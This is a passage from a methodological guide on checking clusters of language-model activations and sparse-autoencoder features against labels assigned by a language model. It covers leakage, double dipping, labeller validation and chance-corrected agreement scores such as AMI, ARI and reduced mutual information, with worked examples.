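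The researcher could also do the reverse, clustering features that fire together and labelling them from the model's weights. Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, to list the tokens that the feature makes more likely. For most features, though, the list has no clear theme. Only 24 to 26% of features in two Gemma 2 models, and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B, met all three of their criteria for a coherent list. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs, ranging in the larger Gemma model from 50% with lenient cutoffs to 10% with strict ones.

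### A judge that reads the same evidence

Liu and Deng classify a feature by whether its top tokens have similar spellings, whether the model represents those tokens similarly, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. To validate this classifier, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct read each feature's top five tokens and decide, without knowing the classifier's verdict, whether they expressed one coherent meaning. The mean kappa between the two was 0.83 over 8 layers for each of six combinations of model and weight matrix.

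The judge did not see the classifier's verdict, but it read the same tokens the classifier had scored. The high kappa therefore shows that the formula classifies a list of tokens much as a language model would, which is what Liu and Deng needed to replace the language model with the formula on a large scale. It doesn't show that the features have those meanings when the model is running, since the judge saw no passages.

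The sample also made agreement easier because it left out features that passed only one or two of the three criteria. For each layer, it included 1,000 features that passed all three and 1,000 that failed all three. Agreement on these clear cases was about 92%. If half of all features passed only one or two criteria, and the judge matched the classifier on half of those, agreement over all features would be 71%.

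To test features in the running model, Liu and Deng switched off those that had passed and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features that had failed. But they measured both changes at the passing feature's top token, and any feature, coherent or not, should affect a token chosen for it more than one chosen for another feature. This is a mild form of double dipping, and measuring each feature at its own top token would avoid it. They also found a large gap when they compared the change in the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, which involves no chosen token. That comparison is better but still uneven, because each passing feature was at its peak on the prompt used, while the comparison feature only had to be active there and have a decoder vector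 of similar length.

### Writing the categories first

A researcher who has already looked at the clusters can write categories that fit them, even without meaning to. For example, a cluster that mixes poems and recipes is evidence against the claim that the clusters follow genre, but if the researcher adds a category called "text in short lines", the same cluster counts as a success. Setting the number of categories equal to the number of clusters is a smaller version of the same mistake.

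Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, show how to avoid this circularity. They used SAE features to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and tested whether features with different kinds of meaning predicted activity in different regions. They took five kinds of meaning, including emotion, social life and location, from three earlier neuroscience programmes. They predicted a link between a kind of meaning and a brain region only if at least two of the programmes had reported it, and they completed these predictions before examining any SAE results. The observed pattern had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predictions. Because they took the kinds of meaning from earlier work rather than from the features, they couldn't have adjusted them to produce this result.

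Someone with no earlier research to draw on can write the list of categories from the claim itself and try it out on texts that are then left out of the study. The list should define each category and include an option for texts that fit none of them. Without that option, the labeller has to put those texts in a category anyway, perhaps based on their length or style.

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, took their categories from the clusters. They wanted to see which subjects were missing from collections of recorded speech, so they grouped texts into 64 clusters using text embeddings. For each cluster, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received texts from near the centre, and texts from neighbouring clusters as counterexamples, and wrote a title, a description and rules for what belonged. A language model then read texts that had not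 been used in the naming, one at a time, and picked the best match from the 64 descriptions. It chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

Using new texts was sensible, because a description can fit the examples it was written from but no others. But the 56% measures how well the names fit the clusters, and it would be high for any clusters that a reader can learn to recognise. If someone sorted texts by their first letter, the language model would write descriptions such as "texts that begin with B" and then sort new texts almost perfectly. The same clusters would score close to chance against a list of subjects written beforehand. The test suited Cuervo and colleagues, who needed readable names for a chart. The difference matters more in *Base Models Know How to Reason*, which counts success at a similar test towards the quality of the clustering.

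### What the labeller and the network read

The labeller should receive only the text of one item and the list of categories. Knowing an item's cluster would spoil the test, but less direct clues can too. If a researcher sends texts in batches of twenty from a file still sorted by cluster, each text arrives with others from its cluster. A labeller that has just called nineteen texts "sport" may well call a doubtful twentieth "sport" too. Sending one text per request removes this influence. If that costs too much, shuffling the file at least keeps the influence from following the clusters.

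In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) had to show their labeller whole clusters because they were describing the clusters themselves. They divided the activations of two models into between 1,000 and 32,000 regions. GPT-5-mini read 25 passages that fitted a region especially well, then classified the region as narrow, such as uses of the word "in", or broad, such as films. It could also answer that there was no pattern, but neither it nor the graduate students who checked it chose this often.

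That is encouraging, but 25 passages from the core of a region look more alike than its typical members do, and readers are good at finding patterns. Including some sets of 25 random passages would have shown how often the labeller reports a pattern that isn't there.

A leak can also come from the network's prompt. Iyer and colleagues asked each model which emotion a comment expressed and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. This caused no leak because they compared the clusters with human labels. But if a language model had supplied the labels by answering the same question, the comparison would largely have been between two language models' answers. To study how a network represents emotion when the prompt doesn't ask about it, a researcher should give the network only the comment and put the question only to the labeller.

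### When the labels build the graph

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used a language model's judgements to build the graph in which they looked for communities. They wanted to know whether the parts of a language model are organised by cognitive skills, as regions of the human brain partly are. They took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and had ChatGPT 3.5 judge which skills, such as planning or working memory, each question required, which gave a count for every skill in every dataset.

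Next, they pruned three versions of the Llama model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least for it. The modules here are weight matrices within the model's layers, and a module counted as important for a dataset if it kept most of its weights and pruning changed accuracy little. Multiplying the two tables connected skills to modules:

$$B^{SM}_{ik}=\sum_j B^{SD}_{ij}\,B^{DM}_{jk}, \qquad P^{S}_{ab}=\sum_k B^{SM}_{ak}\,B^{SM}_{bk}$$

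Here *B^SD* is the number of questions in dataset *j* that need skill *i*, and *B^DM* is the importance of module *k* for dataset *j*. The second formula gives the strength of the link between skills *a* and *b*, which is high if they rely on the same modules. Bhandari and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm to find communities of skills, then compared them with categories from cognitive science, such as memory, executive function and social cognition.

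ChatGPT's judgements enter the analysis through *B^SD*. If ChatGPT always listed two skills for the same questions, those skills would have identical counts and therefore identical links to every other skill, whatever the Llama models' weights. So if the communities had matched the cognitive categories, the match might have reflected only ChatGPT's view of which skills belong together.

There was hardly any match. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models and all levels of pruning. The leak could have raised or lowered this score. If ChatGPT labelled most questions as needing one skill from each category, say reasoning, working memory and reading comprehension, its labels would link skills across categories and hide any organisation by category within the network. The low score therefore doesn't establish how the Llama models are organised.

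They also linked modules by how similar their skills were, found communities in the resulting network, and tested whether the communities had different distributions of skills. The p-values were consistently below 0.05, but the result is circular. An algorithm that groups modules by their skills will produce groups with different skills, so we learn little about the model from this test.

Bhandari and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is more informative because accuracy on a task doesn't depend on ChatGPT's opinion of the skills involved. They trained only the modules in the community that matched a set of skills, and compared this with training the same number of random modules, training all modules, and no training. Training the matched community changed the weights most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training random modules. Training all modules gave the highest accuracy. Whatever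 the communities represent, knowing them didn't help the researchers choose which modules to train.

### Choosing the layer, the number of clusters and the seed

A researcher with 32 layers, ten possible numbers of clusters and five random starts has 1,600 partitions to choose from. Reporting the one that agrees best with the labels is double dipping. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes the same problem in an early neuroscience study, whose authors chose their time windows after seeing where the difference appeared. The catalogue commends them for saying so, since researchers often alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they can't remember which came first. If each of 20 independent settings has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers give similar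 clusters. A researcher can correct for the search when calculating the chance level.

Not searching over settings is simpler. Shafran and colleagues took layers about one third and two thirds of the way through each model, used 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, and reported how the results varied. Liu and Deng were less strict. They set their cutoffs after inspecting features by hand, but then checked how much the choice mattered. With cutoffs anywhere from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the pattern across layers had a rank correlation with the original of at least 0.95 for the tokens that features promote, but as low as 0.72 for the tokens that features respond to.

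A researcher can also choose the settings from the activations alone, for instance by silhouette or by how stable the clusters are across random starts. This is safe because the labels play no part. The NeuroCogMap study chose the number of clusters by a language model's ratings, which is riskier if a language model also supplies the labels. However, the silhouette may favour far fewer clusters than would best match the labels, as it did in Iyer and colleagues' data.

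A researcher who splits the texts into two parts can use the labels on the first part to choose settings. With k-means, this means fitting the centres on the first part, picking the layer and number of clusters that agree best with its labels, and then fixing these choices. The researcher then assigns each text in the second part to its nearest centre and scores that part once. The split should keep documents whole so that passages from the same article don't end up on both sides. Guo and colleagues, for example, always tested their predictions of brain activity on whole stories left out of training. The random start isn't worth optimising, so the researcher can try several starts and report the median score.

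### How accurate the labeller is

Even a labeller that knows nothing about the clusters may be bad at recognising the target attribute. The usual check is to have people label a sample of the same texts, also without seeing the clusters, and calculate Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose people call 10% of emails angry. A labeller that calls every email calm agrees with them 90% of the time, but *p_e* is also 90%, so kappa is 0. If a labeller instead calls 10% of emails angry and still agrees with people 90% of the time, *p_e* is 82% and kappa is 0.44.

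Guo and colleagues checked GPT-4 this way after it had sorted SAE features into five types, including semantic and syntactic. Two graduate students reviewed 500 features per layer, and kappa was 0.81. They changed 11% of the "semantic" labels, and agreement on the leftover type was only 0.58. Guo and colleagues write that the students relabelled features, which suggests they could see GPT-4's answers. If so, the kappa is probably higher than if the students had labelled the features from scratch. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that using one language model to categorise another's features may introduce shared biases.

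Kappa has no natural pass mark. People disagree with one another too, so a kappa of 0.6 may be excellent for irony and poor for language. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the language model with individual human annotators. Their test needs at least three people, who label the same 50 to 100 items, and it leaves out one person at a time:

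1. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the language model, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Let *ρᶠ* be the proportion of items on which the language model's share is at least as high as the person's, and *ρʰ* the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether *ρᶠ* is greater than *ρʰ* − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the cost of human work.
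4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The language model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the language model ties with the person left out on 70, does better on 12 and does worse on 18. Then *ρᶠ* is 0.82 and *ρʰ* is 0.88. The language model beats this person with *ε* = 0.2, the value Calderon and colleagues use for experts (p = 0.006), but not with *ε* = 0.1, their value for crowd workers (p = 0.23).

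The larger allowance for experts makes sense when deciding whom to hire, because experts are expensive, but less so when judging clusters, because saving money on labels doesn't make them more accurate. Someone who wants to know how far to trust the labels should use a small *ε* or report *ρᶠ* and *ρʰ*.

On nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one combination of language model and prompt passed the test, but results varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed for colour features but had difficulty with shape. A labeller's success with one attribute is therefore weak evidence about another, and a researcher should run the test on the category list they will use. The test also takes human consensus as its standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that a labeller which always gives the majority's answer does as well as possible, even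 if the majority is wrong.

Shafran and colleagues used this test to validate GPT-5-mini against graduate students. A pass would mean that GPT-5-mini describes a set of 25 passages about as well as a student does. The test doesn't show whether those passages represent their region, because the students judged the same kind of selection.

Often no single group of people has labelled every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found this in 11 of its 20 datasets and presents a test for such cases. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one human label per item with the language model's, and measures how much agreement among the labels changes. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by up to a tenth. If people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall to 0.56.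 The language model passes if the fall stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples. About 100 items are often enough.

Language models passed this test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from five prompting methods, though five attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck. They advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, people barely agree about the attribute, so there is little basis for calling a labeller's answers correct.

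Both tests assess the labels as a whole. A sample of 100 texts spread over 20 clusters has only about five in each, far too few to show whether the labeller's mistakes are concentrated in particular clusters.

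## Calculating the agreement score and its chance level

Once every item has a cluster and a label, a researcher can count how many items fall into each combination of the two. Statisticians call the result a contingency table, and the usual agreement scores depend on nothing else. Suppose a labeller has called 50 of 100 passages "law" and the other 50 "chemistry", and k-means has put 50 passages in each of two clusters:

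| | Law | Chemistry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Cluster 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

### Mutual information

A passage's label has one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss, when its cluster is unknown. Knowing the cluster allows a correct guess 80% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.722 bits. The difference, 0.278 bits, is the information the clusters provide about the labels, called the mutual information.

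For a general table, let *n_ij* be the number of items in cluster *i* with label *j*, *a_i* the size of cluster *i*, *b_j* the number of items with label *j*, and *N* the number of items. The entropy of the clusters *C* and their mutual information with the labels *L* are

$$H(C)=-\sum_i \frac{a_i}{N}\log_2\frac{a_i}{N}, \qquad I(C;L)=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{a_i\,b_j}$$

The entropy of the labels, *H(L)*, has the same form with *b_j* in place of *a_i*. Each term of *I* compares the count in a cell with *a_i b_j / N*, the count expected if clusters and labels were unrelated. In this example, the expected count is 25 in every cell.

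Mutual information can't exceed either entropy, so its maximum varies from one study to another. Normalized mutual information (NMI) therefore divides it by the average of the two entropies:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(C;L)}{\tfrac12\,[H(C)+H(L)]}$$

Both entropies are 1 bit in the example, so NMI is also 0.278. NMI is on a different scale from the percentage of correct guesses, so it can be this low even though the clusters predict the label 80% of the time. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) divides by the geometric mean of the entropies instead. The widely used Python function *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score*, from scikit-learn, uses the arithmetic mean by default. The two means give different results when the entropies differ, so researchers should state which one they used.

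### Counting pairs

The Rand index is the fraction of pairs of items on which the clusters and labels agree. The 100 passages make 4,950 pairs. In 1,650 of them, the two passages share both a cluster and a label, and in another 1,700 they share neither. Clusters and labels therefore agree on 3,350 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.677. Unrelated clusters and labels of these sizes would agree on half of all pairs, so 0.677 doesn't necessarily indicate better agreement than 0.278.

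The adjusted Rand index (ARI) takes this into account. Writing $\binom{m}{2}$ for the number of pairs among *m* items,

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\tfrac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

*E* is the number of pairs expected to share both a cluster and a label by chance. In the example, 2,450 pairs share a cluster and 2,450 share a label, so *E* is about 1,213. The ARI is then (1,650 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213) = 0.353.

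### What counts as chance

Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, describe the general form that ARI shares with Cohen's kappa:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{expected score}}$$

The expected score depends on the model of chance. The usual choice is the permutation model, which keeps the size of every cluster and label group and shuffles which items have which label. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) also considers random clusterings that keep only the number of clusters, and random clusterings of any kind. The permutation model suits a comparison with a labeller because it takes both partitions as given and tests only whether they match. Lippitt and colleagues show that an adjusted score may never rise above 0 if the model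 of chance is badly chosen.

Vinh and colleagues applied the same adjustment to mutual information. Under the permutation model, the count in each cell follows a known distribution, so they could calculate the expected mutual information exactly:

$$E[I]=\sum_{i,j}\sum_{n}\frac{n}{N}\log_2\!\frac{N\,n}{a_i b_j}\;\frac{\binom{b_j}{n}\binom{N-b_j}{a_i-n}}{\binom{N}{a_i}},\qquad \text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12\,[H(C)+H(L)]-E[I]}$$

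The fraction at the end of the first formula is the probability that *n* items fall in the cell. In the example, *E[I]* is only 0.007 bits, so the adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 0.273, almost the same as NMI.

The correction matters more when clusters are small. If a researcher assigns the same 100 passages at random to 20 clusters of five, the clusters provide 0.160 bits about the labels on average, 22 times as much as two random clusters of 50. In a random cluster of five, four or five passages often have the same label by chance, which looks like information. Vinh and colleagues compared thousands of random clusterings with a fixed "true" one. Average NMI rose with the number of clusters, while average ARI and AMI stayed close to 0.

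### Splitting the clusters

Now suppose the researcher asks for four clusters, and k-means splits each of the original clusters evenly. Two of the new clusters contain 20 law passages and 5 chemistry passages each, and the other two contain 5 law passages and 20 chemistry passages each. A passage's cluster still predicts its label 80% of the time, and the mutual information is still 0.278 bits. But the entropy of the clusters has risen from 1 bit to 2, so NMI falls to 0.278 / 1.5 = 0.185.

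The table below compares these clusterings with two others: four single-label clusters of 25 passages each, and 100 clusters of one passage each.

| Score | Two clusters | Four clusters | Four pure clusters | 100 single passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.278 | 0.278 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NMI | 0.278 | 0.185 | 0.667 | 0.262 |
| ARI | 0.353 | 0.167 | 0.492 | 0 |
| AMI | 0.273 | 0.173 | 0.662 | 0 |
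| AMI as a share of the labels' information | 0.273 | 0.258 | 0.985 | 0 |
| Reduced mutual information, as a share | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.980 | 0 |

NMI, ARI and AMI all fall by a third or more when the clusters split, although the clusters predict the labels as well as before. These scores measure how closely two partitions match, and four clusters can't exactly match two labels. Four error-free clusters have an ARI of only 0.492. A researcher who sees an ARI of 0.5 therefore needs the contingency table to tell whether the clusters mix the labels or only subdivide them.

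The same problem can distort comparisons between layers or clustering methods. If one method returns 50 clusters and another 800, the scores reflect both how fine the clusters are and how well they follow the labels. The simplest remedy is to compare the methods at the same number of clusters. Bolik and colleagues did this when comparing sparse autoencoder features with the original activations. They clustered words with a method related to k-means and always used as many clusters as there were human categories.

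Lippitt and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of ARI that reaches 1 when one partition subdivides the other. It replaces the average of the two pair counts in the denominator with the smaller count. This score is 0.353 for the two clusters and 0.340 for the four.

### Two biases in normalized mutual information

The last column of the table shows a more serious fault. A researcher learns nothing from putting every passage in its own cluster, but doing so gives an NMI of 0.262, higher than the 0.185 for the four useful clusters. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace such results to two biases.

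One bias comes from ignoring the bits needed to send the contingency table. Mutual information measures how many bits one saves when sending the labels to someone who already has the clusters. The sender has to transmit the contingency table, then specify which passages in each cluster have which label. Ordinary mutual information counts only the bits for the second step. With 100 single-passage clusters, the table already gives every passage's label, so the second step needs no bits and the clusters appear to save all the bits needed to send the labels. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* likewise finds that the distortion is greatest when an algorithm returns more communities than exist.

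The other bias comes from dividing by an average that includes the entropy of the clusters. A finer clustering has higher entropy, which lowers its NMI even if it provides the same amount of information about the labels. The two biases act in opposite directions and partly cancel, but they aren't necessarily equal in size.

Jerdee and colleagues correct both. Their reduced mutual information includes the cost of the table, which they calculate with a code that is efficient for both even and uneven tables. They then divide by the reduced mutual information of the labels with themselves:

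$$\text{score}=\frac{I_{\text{red}}(C;L)}{I_{\text{red}}(L;L)}$$

The agreement score is the share of the information in the labels that the clusters provide. In the example, sending the 100 labels takes 100 bits without the clusters, 77.8 bits with the two clusters, and 2 bits if the clusters are identical to the labels. The score is therefore (100 − 77.8) / (100 − 2) = 0.227. With four clusters, the larger table raises the total to 81.4 bits, and the score falls to 0.190. If each passage is its own cluster, the score is 0.

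To see whether the choice of score matters in practice, Jerdee and colleagues generated artificial networks of 200 to 51,200 nodes with known communities. They ran six algorithms on these networks and compared the best three in detail. These were InfoMap and two versions of modularity maximisation, one with a standard setting and one with a setting that favours small communities.

InfoMap scored highest on every measure for large networks with strong communities. On networks that were smaller or had weaker communities, the small-communities version mostly ranked first by NMI, while the standard version tended to do better by the reduced score. The small-communities version often found far too many groups, and it got high NMI scores even on networks whose communities were too weak for any algorithm to detect.

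The experiment also shows why both corrections are needed. When Jerdee and colleagues changed only the denominator, the results got worse, because ordinary NMI's penalty for fine clusterings had been offsetting some of the other bias. On the 100 single passages, this half-corrected score would be 1, the maximum.

### Choosing a score

AMI and reduced mutual information gave fairly similar rankings in these tests. Jerdee and colleagues prefer the reduced version, partly because AMI still indicated structure in some networks where detection had probably failed. AMI should be good enough for most comparisons between clusters and language-model labels, and it is more familiar. When one clustering is finer than the other, dividing by the labels' information alone is better, as in the fifth row of the table. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman's Python package *clustering-mi* calculates both scores this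 way. By default it treats the second list as the reference, so the labels should go second.

The labels are a reference only in the sense that they stay fixed while the clusterings vary. If a researcher changes the list of categories, the amount of information in the labels also changes, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends ARI when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unequal and some are small. ARI counts pairs of items, so large groups have most of the influence on the score. A group of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, 110 times as many as the 45 in a group of 10. Language-model labels often include a few common topics and many rare ones, and AMI suits them better in that case.

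Features don't always fit into a partition. A feature for "Tuesday" might belong both with the days of the week and with features for timetables, and some algorithms allow such overlaps. The Omega index extends ARI to this case. For each pair of features, one counts the groups they share in the clustering and the groups they share in the labels. Let *p_k* and *q_k* be the proportions of pairs that share exactly *k* groups in each. Then

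$$\Omega=\frac{\text{proportion of pairs with equal counts}-\sum_k p_k q_k}{1-\sum_k p_k q_k}$$

*Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) uses this index as its main score because it corrects for chance. Computing it can take too much memory, since the program keeps a count for every pair of features that shares a group, and a group of 20,000 features contains about 200 million pairs. *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers* (2026) calls the index harsh because two features that share two clusters but only one label count as a complete disagreement.

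The alternatives also have problems. McDaid, Greene and Hurley developed a version of NMI for overlapping groups in *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms* (2011), but *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers* notes that its scores need a further adjustment before they can be compared across datasets. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) averages a separate score for each item, and the item scores also show where two clusterings disagree. However, the average can reach its maximum for clearly different clusterings. For example, one can arrange seven features in seven overlapping groups of three so that every pair shares exactly one group, and the method scores this arrangement as identical to a single group of all seven. The Omega index also fails on this example because its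 formula becomes 0/0.

A researcher who doesn't need overlapping groups can avoid these difficulties by assigning each feature to the group it fits best and using AMI.

### Shuffling the labels

AMI subtracts the average agreement expected by chance, but a single random shuffle can land well above the average. To find out how often chance alone would reach the observed score, one can shuffle the labels many times. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the procedure for comparing the internal representations of two networks, and it works the same way for clusters and labels:

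1. Calculate the real score, *s*.
2. Leave the clusters as they are and shuffle the labels among the passages. Calculate the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 *K* times.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as *s*, add one, and divide by *K* + 1. This is the p-value.

Adding one counts the real arrangement as one of the possible shuffles, so the p-value is never 0. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles, so their p-values can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005. With 999 shuffles, the minimum is 0.001. Shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the clusters or label groups, so mutual information, NMI and AMI all give the same p-value.

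Gröger and colleagues also turn the result into a score that starts from a demanding zero point. They take the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed and calculate

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

In the two-cluster example, the threshold corresponds to a table with 30 and 20 in place of 40 and 10, which has an NMI of 0.029. The calibrated NMI is therefore (0.278 − 0.029) / (1 − 0.029) = 0.256. Any score at or below the threshold is set to 0.

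Shuffling the labels assumes that any passage could have had any other passage's label. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items need restricted shuffles, which keep the groups intact.

The formula for AMI makes the same assumption, and the error can be large. In the earlier example of 8,000 tokens from 40 passages, with two equal clusters and two equal label groups, AMI subtracts 0.00009 bits for chance. If each passage's tokens share a cluster and a label, the correct amount is 0.019 bits, about 200 times as much. The researcher can find the correct amount by shuffling the labels of whole passages and averaging the mutual information over the shuffles.

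### Reporting the best of many partitions

The previous section described a researcher with 1,600 partitions to choose from, made with different layers, numbers of clusters and random starts. Suppose each partition divided 100 passages at random into two clusters of 50, independently of the others. The highest NMI among them would have a median of 0.096. If the researcher had tested only one partition, that score would have a p-value of about 0.0006, but the best of 1,600 random partitions will score at least this high more often than not.

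Gröger and colleagues solve this problem by repeating the search on shuffled data, which they call aggregation-aware calibration:

1. Score all 1,600 partitions against the real labels and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, score all 1,600 partitions against the same shuffled labels, and again record only the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima, using the same formulas for the p-value and the threshold as before.

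Using the same shuffle for every partition matters because neighbouring layers tend to give similar clusters. Searching through 1,600 nearly identical partitions adds little chance of finding a high score by luck. Shuffling separately for each partition would ignore this similarity, making the shuffled maxima too high and the test too strict.

The procedure takes little compute because the clusters don't depend on the labels, so the researcher runs k-means only once for each partition. A thousand shuffles then require 1.6 million contingency tables, which a computer can produce quickly.

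Calibrating each partition separately doesn't correct for picking the best one afterwards. Gröger and colleagues tested this on artificial networks of 2 to 128 layers filled with random numbers. The highest similarity between two unrelated networks rose with the number of layers, even when they calibrated every pair of layers separately. It stopped rising only when they calibrated the maximum itself.

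They also derived a limit on how fast the maximum can grow. If all *M* scores have the same chance average μ, and their upward fluctuations are no more extreme than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then for some constant *c*

$$E[\text{maximum}]\le \mu+c\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

The last term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of partitions, so going from 10 partitions to 1,600 raises it by a factor of only 1.8. Most of the increase therefore comes early in a search, and trying even ten partitions calls for a correction.

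The assumption of a common average fails if the researcher uses NMI to search over different numbers of clusters, because NMI's chance level rises with the number of clusters. The search would then tend to pick the largest number, even with random labels. Calibration would still give a valid p-value for the maximum score, but the selected partition would be a poor choice. Using AMI in the search largely avoids this bias.

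The repeated search has to include everything the researcher varied. If they also tried three prompts for the labeller and kept the one that agreed best, each shuffle should reorder the passages in the same way for all three sets of labels, and the maximum should be taken over all 4,800 scores. The search can't repeat choices the researcher made informally, such as dropping layers that looked uninteresting in plots. Splitting the texts into two parts and scoring the second part only once, as described in the previous section, handles such choices better.

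### How precise the score is

A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the score. A confidence interval shows how much the score might change with a different sample of texts, which the p-value doesn't show. There seems to be no published procedure for calculating this interval for clusters and language-model labels, but the standard bootstrap, a resampling method, is easy to adapt.

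If there are 20 documents, the researcher draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate the score on all the passages from the drawn documents, keeping each passage's cluster and label. After 2,000 repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

Drawing whole documents instead of single passages can make the interval much wider. If the 100 passages in the example come from 100 different documents, the 95% interval for NMI runs from about 0.15 to 0.47. If they come from 20 documents with five passages each, and passages from the same document always share a cluster and a label, the NMI is still 0.278, but the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.76. The data can then hardly distinguish a very weak match from a strong one. Drawing single passages would give the narrow interval in both cases.

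Copies of the same document agree with each other perfectly, which raises the resampled scores, though only slightly if every cluster contains many documents. If the average of the resampled scores is well above the original score, the interval is too high, and the study probably needs more documents or fewer clusters. The interval also treats the clusters as fixed. To account for how much the clustering varies, the researcher can rerun k-means on each resample.

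### Agreement that isn't chance

Adjusted scores, shuffles and intervals account for clusters and labels matching by luck, but not for a match caused by a shared bias. In the earlier example of customer emails, suppose 50 of 100 are long, 50 are short, and half of each group are actually angry. The clusters separate long from short perfectly, and the labeller calls 40 of the long emails angry but only 10 of the short ones.

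The contingency table of clusters against labels is the same as for the law and chemistry passages, with 40 and 10 in one row and 10 and 40 in the other. AMI is 0.273, 999 shuffles give a p-value of 0.001, and if every email comes from a different customer, the confidence interval is well above 0. But a table of the clusters against the emails' actual anger would have 25 in every cell and a mutual information of 0. You therefore can't tell this case from the law and chemistry one using any score calculated only from the table of clusters against labels.

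## What agreement proves, and how shared errors inflate it

Let *C* be an item's cluster, *L* its label and *Y* its target attribute, such as whether the customer who wrote an email was angry. The researcher wants to know *I(C;Y)*, the number of bits of information the clusters provide about the attribute, which measures the clusters' validity. Without knowing *Y*, they can only calculate *I(C;L)*, the agreement between the clusters and the labels.

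### Independence within each category

Clusters and labels are never independent in the ordinary sense, because the network and the labeller process the same text. If both respond to anger, that alone will make them agree. The useful condition is conditional independence, which means that once you know whether an email is angry, knowing its cluster doesn't help you predict its label.

The labeller will have mislabelled some angry emails as calm. Under conditional independence, the share of angry emails it mislabels is the same in every cluster, and so is the share of calm emails it mislabels. The condition fails if the labeller mostly mislabels short angry emails and the clustering puts short emails together.

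*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that classifiers may come close to this condition if they resemble advisers who haven't communicated, or if they have different designs or independent sources of information. Hiding the clusters from the labeller prevents communication, but the labeller still reads the same text as the network being clustered and often has a similar design.

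### A bound and an identity

Let *I(C;L|Y)* be the mutual information between clusters and labels within each category of *Y*, averaged over the categories in proportion to their size. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when clusters and labels are conditionally independent. Three steps connect it to the score:

1. Count the bits that the cluster provides about the label and the attribute together. One can count the attribute first and then the label, or the other way round, and the total is the same:

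$$I(C;Y)+I(C;L\mid Y)=I(C;L)+I(C;Y\mid L)$$

2. Rearrange this to isolate the score:

$$I(C;L)=I(C;Y)+I(C;L\mid Y)-I(C;Y\mid L)$$

3. Under conditional independence, the middle term on the right is 0. The last term can't be negative, so

$$I(C;L)\le I(C;Y)$$

If the condition holds, the score is therefore a conservative estimate of validity. The last term in step 2 is the information about the attribute that the clusters contain and the labels lack, so a careless labeller makes good clusters look worse than they are. If the condition fails, the middle term can raise the score above the clusters' validity.

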